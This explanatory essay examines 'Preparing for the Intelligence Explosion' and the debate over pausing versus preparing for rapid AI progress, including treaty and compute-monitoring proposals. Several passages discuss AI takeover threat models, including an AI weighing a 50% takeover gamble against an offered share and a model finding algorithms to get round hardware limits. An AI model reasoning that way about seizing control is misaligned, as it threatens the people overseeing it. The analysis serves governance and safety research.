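# Slowing AI down or preparing for it: the pause objection to "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

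## What does the paper want the world to prepare for?

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI's capability and the amount of research it does, driven largely by AI systems taking over the work of improving AI. People who expect one often expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Much of their worry has been about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

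In March 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this worry was justified but too narrow. They reject the "all or nothing" view of AI, in which either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and AI solves everything else. MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could get through an intelligence explosion in good shape. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that the decade would bring a wide range of problems, many of them not about AI. They recommend preparedness, meaning work done before an intelligence explosion to help institutions and people handle those problems better.

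### A century in a decade

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" starts its argument from two growth rates, both 2025 estimates. Human research effort, the number of researchers times their average productivity, grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, and the paper uses 4%. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution, was growing about 25-fold a year.

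The 25 is the product of two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Meanwhile, the computing power available for running models, as opposed to training them, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends mean the world can run 25 times as many equally able AI workers each year, not counting the gains from making each worker smarter.

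Neither trend had slowed by 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold each year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold. The price figure depends heavily on what one counts. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. An argument about research effort depends on completed tasks being cheap, so the figure of 25 is uncertain.

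The estimate of AI's growth rate can be quite rough and still support the argument. If AI does a thousandth as much research as people do in a given year, then at the paper's growth rates, total research effort grows by about 6% over the next twelve months, which hardly anyone would notice. The year after, it grows by 60%. The year after that, it grows almost tenfold, because AI has overtaken human researchers and the total now follows AI's growth rate. If AI's rate were lower, this would take more years, but growth would still accelerate in the same way.

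More research does not convert one-for-one into more technology, and the authors allow for that with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. With research effort growing 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" defines a century of progress as a hundred years of growth at that rate. For technology to grow ten times faster, research effort must immediately jump about 21.5-fold, then grow 40% a year to keep up with the harder ideas. Over ten years, research effort grows roughly 620-fold in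 total, or about one doubling a year.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes a conservative scenario in which research effort still grows far more than a century of progress in a decade would require. The scenario assumes that training runs can no longer grow and that AI gets no compounding boost from improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold in total, which the paper's model converts into more than three hundred years of progress. Laboratory work, drug trials and pilot plants would slow progress, so the paper raises the required increase to 10,000-fold. It still judges a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That decade would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, which the paper considered likely within twenty years and possible well within ten.

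The argument is weakest in its assumption about how well research can be divided among workers. If experiments have to wait for one another, the last AI researchers added may have nothing to do. A footnote in the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, considers a more pessimistic model in which adding researchers yields much less. In that model, the same ten million-fold increase makes technology grow by 19.6% a year, while a century of progress in a decade requires about 15%. Growth exceeds that requirement only if the model leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find, and the paper concedes that on this model "the case no longer seems clear".

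How far AI can improve itself without new chips is also unsettled. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that this self-improvement would make progress accelerate. Their colleagues James Tillman and Tom Davidson were still discussing what might stop it in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). One possible obstacle is that some breakthroughs, including the transformer design behind today's language models, show their benefits only at large scale, which is a problem for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

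### Why speed itself is the problem

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a decade would feel like by imagining that everything people invented, discovered and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would walk on the moon in mid-1929, the first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would last about seven months.

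The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in Cuba, lasted 13 days. In the compressed century, it arrives in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov has less than an hour to persuade his submarine's captain, who believes war has begun, not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

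The example works only because Kennedy still thinks at his ordinary speed. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen sooner. The paper's concern is asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people do not. To isolate this asymmetry, the paper gives a second version of the example, in which the century keeps its real length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

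Institutions have fixed speeds too. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. They expect AI advisers to help officials decide faster, but a human would still have to read the advice and a committee would still have to meet. They claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with a fast century, not that a fast century would be worse than a slow one.

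### The grand challenges

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calls the most important problems and opportunities of this period grand challenges. Informally, a grand challenge is a development whose handling significantly changes how good the future is. The exact definition uses the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. A development is a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it shift the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of that difference.

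That is a much lower bar than the more familiar idea of an existential risk, which concerns the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A technology that let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources would qualify as a grand challenge, though humanity would keep most of its prospects. Good things can qualify as well, if society could waste them. The main kinds are:

- AI takeover, in which misaligned systems outsmart people and take control from them
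- destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and vastly larger nuclear arsenals
- concentration of power, for instance in a ruler whose automated army and bureaucracy no longer need willing human supporters
- lock-in of values, if a regime can copy its ideology into AI systems that never waver
- digital minds, and what rights or protection they should have if they can suffer
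- space, where whoever grabs resources first could turn a brief technical lead into lasting dominance
- competitive pressures that reward whichever country or company takes the most risks
- damage to, or improvement of, society's ability to reason, through AI persuasion on one side and AI fact-checking and forecasting on the other
- abundance, and whether many people or few get to share in it
- developments nobody has thought of yet

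Nobody can measure a thousandth of the value of the future, so in practice the list rests on the authors' judgement about which developments meet the threshold. Several entries also conflict with each other. For example, merging all advanced AI work into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but give a great deal of power to whoever runs it.

### Why not leave it all to superintelligence?

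A sceptic can agree that every challenge on the list is real and still see no reason to start work on them now. If superintelligence turns out misaligned, it takes over and the other challenges never matter. If it turns out aligned, it will be better at solving them than anyone alive today. On this view, alignment is the only problem to work on for now. Leaving a problem for aligned superintelligence to solve later is deferral, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "punting".

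"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts that some work should be deferred, but argues against deferring everything. According to the paper, searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster, and preparing now for nanotechnology has limited value because the technology is likely to come late.

Some challenges arrive before AI that could help with them. A group could seize a country using AI well short of superintelligence, and better systems built later wouldn't help undo the seizure of power, because the group would control them. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that this danger probably comes earlier than AI takeover, for the sensible reason that an AI-driven takeover is easier when humans who already hold power are helping.

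For other challenges, the chance to act comes well before the challenge itself. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The most interesting of these chances lasts only while no one knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China each have some chance of doing so. Today both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so each has a reason to sign a deal to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason, so the deal is worth something only if the winner cannot back out. The paper acknowledges that making such a commitment credible is very hard, but suggests that AI itself could help, and describes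 "treaty bots" that would verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties.

Treaties also take years to negotiate, and "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" says that superintelligence may not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives typically hold their posts for years, so those in charge when an intelligence explosion starts may well have been chosen before it. Officials who have never used AI advice may not trust it when they need it most. Even someone who is sure that superintelligence will solve a given problem has to care who can consult it and whether they will listen.

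Many of the preparations proposed in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" aim at better decisions in general. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and the United States could not easily use the strongest public models, and the paper recommends that governments change the rules and start training staff. It recommends that developers decide in advance what an AI should do in rare, high-stakes cases, such as an order from the President that may conflict with the Constitution. It also suggests agreeing on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, so that a run of modest advances does not make people complacent. One example is when AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers.

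That last idea has quickly become dated. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. One company's share of lightly supervised work is a different measure from half of all researchers' labour, but reaching that half no longer looks decades away.

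The list also includes AI tools for forecasting and deal-making, early work on the rights of digital beings, limits on claims to resources in space, and, as one item among many, slowing the intelligence explosion itself. Much of this would waste little effort or money if the explosion never comes. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the fire has started.

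A reader who finds all this persuasive may still object that if the harm comes from speed, the world should agree to slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade on a path where the world keeps scaling up AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down". A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI progress. Its extreme form is a pause, which halts the development of more capable AI for a time or until set conditions are met. In 2026 people also began to speak of pacing, which means limiting how fast progress accelerates, especially when AI automates AI research, without stopping it. Any of these would give leaders more time in a crisis like the one Kennedy had 13 days to resolve, and would give treaties and elections more of the years they need.

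## What do MacAskill and Moorhouse say about slowing down instead?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend slowing the intelligence explosion as one way to prepare for it. They give the same reason an objector would, which is that leaders and institutions would have more time to react thoughtfully. But they spend only four short paragraphs on the idea and propose three ways to do it. None is a pause, and one would make the explosion start sooner.

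### Building a lead and spending it on caution

A leading power, such as the United States with its allies, could get far enough ahead to go slowly through the fastest and most dangerous period. It could spend up to the full length of its lead, whether two months or a year, on testing and safety before its nearest rival catches up.

Rivals will try to close the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could persuade them to stay behind by credibly promising to share power and benefits once it has built human-level AI. They think the promise would serve the leader too, because there would be so much wealth to share. They write that having 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

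On average, though, both options give the leader the same amount of pie, so anyone who values the last slice as much as the first has no reason to prefer the certain option. MacAskill makes this point about AI systems in highlights from a 2026 interview, published by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He says an AI that values every dollar equally would be indifferent between a sure $1 million and a coin flip for $2 million. Persuading it not to attempt a takeover with a 50% chance of success would then require offering it half of everything in the world.

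The argument therefore works only if the leader gets diminishing returns from a larger share. Suppose a share of the pie is worth its square root to the leader. A sure 80% is then worth about 0.89, while an 80% chance of everything is worth only 0.8. The leader would be just as happy with a sure 64%, so it could give its rivals up to 36% and do no worse than by gambling. But under this rule the size of the pie makes no difference, because a bigger pie raises the value of both options in the same proportion. Abundance strengthens the case only if people become more cautious about risking a given percentage of their wealth as they get richer.

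MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people do. MacAskill gave figures for this in a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. On standard estimates, he said, an American on $60,000 a year is two-thirds of the way to the best possible life, and one on $2 million is more than 90% of the way. If having nothing counts as zero, an 80% chance of $2 million a year is worth a little over 72% of the best possible life. A person could have that for certain on an income not very far above $60,000, so someone with these preferences would easily choose to share.

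Governments are a harder case because they also want power, which is relative. An 80% share is less attractive if the holder of the other 20% may later try to take more. The bigger problem is that the example gives the leader a one in five chance of losing. A leader with a very strong lead is much less likely to lose, so it has less reason to share. If it is 99% sure to win, the leader in the square-root example will not accept less than about 98% of the pie. A lead big enough to let a country slow down therefore also removes much of its selfish reason to keep rivals happy. As with the deal between the United States and China, it would have to commit early, while it could still lose.

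In the 80,000 Hours interview, during a discussion of who gets the resources of space, the host, Wiblin, suggested that a leading country would find it overwhelmingly tempting to break a promise of this kind. MacAskill replied that voters in a democracy might object, and that other countries could more believably threaten to intervene against a country that broke a treaty. He added that the United States could have tried to dominate the world with its nuclear advantage after the Second World War and chose not to. He accepted that world domination would have taken far more violence than claiming empty space, which makes the example a weaker precedent.

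A country with a lead this large also endangers its own citizens, because someone could seize control of it. MacAskill thinks any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during an intelligence explosion. In Wiblin's highlights, he prefers a coalition to an American project because even five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian. His argument is a reason to take the words "and allies" in the paper's version seriously.

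### Rules worth having anyway

Regulation could slow the fastest period as a side effect. The main example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a requirement that developers test each model for alignment and dangerous capabilities and meet certain conditions before releasing it. A more unusual example is welfare rights for AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. MacAskill explained to 80,000 Hours how such rights would slow progress. If AI systems kept half of the surplus they produced, their owners would have less to reinvest. If changing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, counted as killing it, developers could not make progress at all. He gave the second case as an extreme example and was not proposing it.

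This approach is attractive because nobody has to agree that AI is moving too fast. A government can pass a testing law simply because it wants safe products. But a country that skips the tests would gain on the countries that require them, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rules would probably need international agreement to work. Negotiating that agreement would bring back much of the political difficulty of an open slowdown, although accepting a common testing standard is a smaller concession for a rival than halting.

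To slow an intelligence explosion, a testing law would also have to cover how AI companies use models internally. The explosion would happen largely inside these companies, as models do the research that produces the next models, and a company can use a model this way without ever releasing it. Rules about public release would delay customers' access more than research. But internal use is much harder for outsiders to see.

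### Starting sooner

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, counterintuitively, starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it stretches over more years and its peak is slower.

The reasoning is that an explosion driven by AI improving its own software depends on how much room for improvement is left and how much computing power the AI has. If human researchers find the easier algorithmic improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find quickly. An explosion that starts earlier would also have fewer chips available. At the paper's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, starting two years earlier means starting with about a sixth of the computing power. The world would also have excellent AI advice for longer before the hardest challenges arrived, and it might have more of the wealth that MacAskill and Moorhouse say makes societies more careful.

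An estimate that MacAskill relayed to 80,000 Hours seems to weaken the point about software. His colleague Tom Davidson thought that algorithms might in principle become up to a billion times more efficient, but that AI improving its own software might achieve only about a thousandfold gain before it ran short of computing power. If he is right, using up a tenfold improvement early would still leave far more than the AI could use, though the remaining improvements would be harder to find, which would slow the process somewhat. The estimate does less to weaken the point about chips, since Davidson sees computing power as the real constraint.

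Each year sooner that the intelligence explosion starts leaves a year less for alignment research and treaties. How bad that is depends on how dangerous the first very capable systems will be. In March 2025 MacAskill put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, and called that optimistic by the standards of people who worry about it. Someone who puts it at 70% will not want those systems any earlier, even if progress would then be slower at its peak. In practice, outsiders also can't distinguish a company that speeds up its work on algorithms to slow that later peak from one that is trying to win.

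### What MacAskill has said in interviews

The interviews are with MacAskill alone, so Moorhouse may not share the views in them. In March 2025 MacAskill was more direct than the paper, telling 80,000 Hours that he expected progress to be too fast and that "I do recommend slowing the intelligence explosion". He thought economic growth of about 10% a year would be a good pace, roughly what China managed in its fastest years. An intelligence explosion might bring growth of 50% or 100% a year, or more.

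He also described how a slowdown might come about without a grand moratorium. Most people, he thought, do not want the world to change as quickly as AI could change it, and governments might respond with a thousand small restrictions, environmental rules among them. The usual reply is that countries compete, so none of them can afford to hold back. MacAskill's answer was that countries often end up doing the same thing without any world government to make them:

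- Scientists could have cloned humans for quite some time, and the world has decided against it.
- The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. There was a global outcry and China jailed him. MacAskill thinks China would probably have accepted the practice otherwise.
- During the COVID pandemic no country let people buy a vaccine on the open market. MacAskill added that none ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, which is not quite right, because Britain ran one in 2021, after vaccines were already in use.

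He called this the strongest argument for expecting a slowdown. The examples show that governments can converge on restraint without a treaty, but they are less useful for judging whether governments would do so when it means giving up a lot of wealth or military strength. No country gave up much of either by refusing to clone people, whereas a country that holds back on AI may give up a great deal of both. In He Jiankui's case, the outcry came only after the twins were born. A norm against gene editing can survive one violation, but a single violation of a norm against building superintelligence might make that norm pointless.

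MacAskill did not expect restraint to last either. He compared a slowdown to a dam with a wave building up behind it. As the technology improves, speeding up gets easier and more countries can do it, until one of them can build self-replicating factories that double in number every month. At that rate, one factory becomes about four thousand in a year. On this view, a slowdown only delays the explosion, so the world still has to prepare for it.

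When MacAskill returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, listeners most wanted to know why he was not campaigning for a pause. He said it depended on the timing, and that he was firmly in favour of slowing down, and perhaps pausing, at about the point when AI can do AI research at a human level. He called this a "pause at human level", a phrase he took from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that progress could be both fastest and most dangerous at that point. By then the world would also have better AI to help, and more people would recognise the problem, which would make regulation more likely. Alignment researchers would learn the most from a pause then, because they could study the generation of systems just before the dangerous ones.

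He thought a ban on new training runs now would do harm. Only a few companies are at the frontier, and he finds them "surprisingly sensible", though he says he had expected little. He expected laggards, among which he named China, Meta and xAI, to catch up during a pause, leaving more developers at the frontier, some of them less scrupulous. Companies could also keep buying chips and building factories to make them, so progress would be faster than before if someone then broke the pause. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year through a two-year ban on training, there would be about six times as much of it at the end. He saw more promise in slowing the growth of computing power itself, but worried that idle chip factories and power stations could be readily started up, and that laggards would still catch up.

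His other objection was that effort would be better directed at other measures. He said these would make the world quite a lot safer without imposing massive costs, and were "much, much more likely to happen" than an international pause. One was a US law requiring each frontier developer to have a constitution stating how its AI should behave, and to give the government very good evidence that the model follows it and has no hidden goal.

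MacAskill did support building the means to stop AI development later. When the host argued that the United States and China should prepare a way to halt quickly if alarming evidence came out, he fully agreed. He wanted governments to track how much computing power exists, and he imagined the two countries bringing chips to Switzerland and destroying them together. He thought this would be easier to verify than a promise not to train AI models, because checking the promise might require a mechanism on each chip that reports its activity.

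In January 2026, according to Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, MacAskill published a proposal for a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. He published a short version in February, *Idea* (2026). Governments would agree beforehand on a verifiable threshold, similar to the paper's trigger point. When AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries met to negotiate over AI safety, newly accessible resources, the protection of democracy and rights for digital beings. Most of these are among the paper's grand challenges, so the pause is a form of preparation, meant to give governments time to deal with the challenges beyond AI safety.

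His position seems to have become more detailed between the two interviews without changing direction. He recommended slowing the intelligence explosion in both. The paper's proposal to start sooner already implied that slowing AI before the explosion could be a mistake, and in 2026 he added an explicit argument against pausing now.

### Does the argument depend on a slowdown being unlikely?

It is reasonable to infer that MacAskill and Moorhouse think a slowdown of any kind is unlikely, but they do not say so in the paper. They forecast what happens if the world does not agree to one. MacAskill came closest to calling a slowdown unlikely in March 2025, when he said the challenges needed attention "because it isn't, in fact, what's going to happen". He had just recommended slowing the explosion, so "it" probably means a slowdown, but the remark is imprecise. His 2026 comparison is clearer,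 but there he was discussing an international pause and only ranked it below other measures. He gave no probability in either interview.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for preparing doesn't depend on whether AI development slows down. They never present this argument as a reply to people who want a slowdown, but readers can easily put it together from what they say. Nobody can be sure that a slowdown will happen, and much of the preparation would waste little if it proved unnecessary. Much of it would also help during a slowdown, since officials who understand AI and have already agreed on a threshold will make better use of the extra time.

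An example with invented numbers, which are not MacAskill's or Moorhouse's, shows how the argument works. Say there is a 20% chance of a slowdown. A certain amount of effort spent on preparation is worth 10 if there is no slowdown and 5 if there is one, because in a slowdown people could do some of the work later anyway. On average it is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9

Suppose a slowdown is worth 100. Campaigning for one with the same effort would do better than preparation only if it raised the chance of a slowdown by more than 9 percentage points, from 20% to above 29%.

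The result depends heavily on the value of a slowdown. If a slowdown is worth 1,000, because it greatly reduces the risk that AI takes over, campaigning is the better choice if it raises the chance of one by more than 0.9 percentage points. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless the world slows down can accept every step of the argument and still spend all their time campaigning. If a slowdown has negative value, as MacAskill believes a ban on training now would, campaigning for it is a mistake however likely it is to succeed. His case against pausing today depends more on that belief than on the odds of success.

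The speed of the explosion matters as well. In the March 2025 interview, the host suggested that people might muddle through a century of progress in ten years, but that a century in one year might leave no option but to sound the alarm and slow down. MacAskill agreed that progress could be that fast, and said this was a reason to prepare for the more extreme scenarios. He did not say whether preparation would be enough in those scenarios. If it would not be, the 10 in the example should be smaller and the 100 should probably be larger, and both changes favour campaigning.

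On the other hand, the 5 might be too low. MacAskill had modelled a related question, whether it is better to delay society's permanent commitment to some set of values or institutions, or to improve that commitment. To his surprise, improving it looked more promising. Delay gives people time to reflect, but it also gives those who want power more time to gather it. If a slowdown likewise helps only when people use it well, preparation could be worth more with a slowdown than without one. If the 5 were 15, the average would rise to 11, and a campaign would have to raise the chance of a slowdown by more than 11 points.

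## How do advocates of a pause reply?

Most advocates of a pause were not responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Their best-known argument dates from 2022, more than two years before the paper, and their most detailed plans, from 2025 and 2026, are addressed to governments and AI companies. The direct replies came from readers discussing the paper online, and Moorhouse answered some of them.

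### If alignment fails

One reader wanted a global moratorium on superintelligence and put the chance that superintelligence would end in an AI takeover at about 90%. On this view, takeover matters more than the other challenges on the paper's list of ten, because most of them arise only if humans stay in control. The reader objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, without argument, that alignment is possible, and that they never mention a pause.

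Moorhouse replied that a possible disaster doesn't justify devoting all resources to preventing it. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but couples don't put their whole budget into car safety. The reader answered that car crashes are rare, and that a better comparison would be a wedding where one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars and half the engineers on the guest list expect the mission to be fatal.

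The analogy depends on the odds, so Moorhouse's numbers are more useful. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of takeover at 60% and an optimist puts it at 1%. Other things equal, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the pessimist as to the optimist. Work on the other challenges is useful only if there is no takeover, so the pessimist values it about 0.4 times (40/99) as much as the optimist does. Even a pessimist should therefore value preparation considerably.

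The same numbers also support the reader's case. The pessimist weighs the two kinds of work at 60 to 40 and the optimist at 1 to 99, so their ratios differ by a factor of about 150. Even if they agreed on everything else in the paper, they could divide a budget very differently. At the reader's 90%, preparation for the other challenges keeps only a tenth of its value.

MacAskill puts the chance of AI takeover at 1% to 10%, which lowers the expected value of preparation by a tenth at most. He has remarked that people who put the chance at 70% also support his agenda. Their position is consistent, because by their estimate preparation would keep 30% of its value, and very few people are working on it. But this doesn't answer the case for a pause, because a pause that made takeover less likely would also make preparation more likely to be useful.

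Moorhouse conceded that he and MacAskill should perhaps have emphasised more that pausing is an option. His preference for going ahead depends on how well society has prepared. He would rather a well-prepared society kept making discoveries than stopped indefinitely, but he would rather society stopped than made a great many discoveries at once while badly prepared.

The paper's third way to slow the intelligence explosion is to start it earlier. The reader called this reckless because nobody knows at what point AI research begins to accelerate itself. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it accidentally made a software-driven explosion more likely or brought one forward. He wanted better ways to measure how close AI research is to accelerating itself.

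Starting early also creates a problem for enforcing a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability by a factor of three each year. After three years, inspectors would have to look for clusters of chips one twenty-seventh the size. If human researchers found the easy improvements sooner, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a later pause would be harder to enforce. A world that started early would have fewer chips to inspect, which helps somewhat, but governments can't confiscate widely known algorithms as they can chips.

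### Does calling a pause unlikely make it so?

If the people most worried about AI never ask governments for a slowdown, governments have little reason to consider one. This objection owes most to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that AI safety researchers had dismissed the idea of slowing AI down with hardly any thought. In her telling, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike AI that would save the world and found it very hard, yet they considered it delusional to try to coordinate people not to build a dangerous one. She wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard of ambition. She had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was worth attempting, though her first guess was "probably".

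Some of Grace's examples, such as human cloning, are the same as MacAskill's. She adds nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Valuable technologies also stall when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

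Her list is weakest on military technology, the closest comparison to AI. It includes nuclear and biological weapons, but she adds that these may just not be useful. For superintelligence, she argues instead that if it would probably destroy whoever builds it, nobody gains by building it, so countries don't need a treaty any more than people need one to stop them eating sand. They only need to understand the danger. This is right if they agree that building it would probably destroy them, but a government that puts the danger at 5% and expects an enormous prize may still want to build it.

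The charge of making a pause unlikely applies more to MacAskill's 2026 interview than to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives no odds of one. His best defence is that people deciding what to work on need honest odds, and exaggerating the chance of a pause would mislead them.

Advocates can give honest odds of a pause and still campaign for one. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it is good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that probably won't listen.

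By November 2026, Grace was arguing less about feasibility and more about stakes. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace 2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters vastly more than making sure not to stop too much. She thinks badly designed rules will very often just slow things down by accident, which she considers a minor harm. The best answer to her is MacAskill's case against a ban on training now, because he fears that a ban would make AI less safe.

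### Is there time to prepare?

Some advocates accept most of the challenges the paper lists but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the world may soon pass a point of no return, when AI takes over AI research and improves faster than humans can follow. People might still approve each step, but they would depend on AI to give them simplified explanations of its discoveries. Countries could also pass such a point gradually, by relying on AI for their economies and armies until they could no longer remove it.

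The Cuban Missile Crisis example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives advocates of a pause some support. A president with 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum will do better with good preparation, but several extra days would probably help much more.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the right choices can make the risks from AI very small. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need China's agreement.

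In the first way of slowing down that "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" discusses, a leading country uses its lead to proceed more cautiously. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both the United States and China would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

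Milder measures would gain less time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the rule but wants a longer wait.

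MacAskill's argument depends on how small the risk of catastrophe has to be. Someone who would accept a 5% chance could settle for a shorter slowdown than someone who insists on one in ten thousand. Scher and colleagues think even 10% is plainly unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as with nuclear power. MacAskill's own range goes up to 10%, so by their standard he already has enough reason to want a halt.

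Advocates of a pause would also reject MacAskill's plan to wait and pause at human level. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government waiting for the right moment may miss it. Stopping also gets harder once a dangerous model exists, because inspectors then have to control every use of it as well as preventing large training runs, and the model may discover algorithms that get round limits on hardware. If AI's abilities grow smoothly and companies measure them honestly, MacAskill's timing is better, because alignment researchers would have more advanced models to study. If abilities jump suddenly, waiting would be very risky.

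None of this makes preparation useless, but it does undercut any hope that preparation alone would be enough.

### What advocates would do

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

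The deal he has in mind could take two forms. One is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presented in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under it, the United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take joint control of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. They would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds. AIs at that level would work on alignment in heavily guarded data centres until people could trust their successors.

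Plan A is designed to be temporary. According to Alexander, arms-control treaties tend to collapse, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. By the project's calculation, China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it secretly used the missing 1.5% of chips for a military AI. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train dangerous AI on university equipment. Alexander adds his own worry that a long delay leaves the world exposed to pandemics and nuclear wars that AI might have prevented.

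The other form is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. It is much closer to a full stop and could last for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

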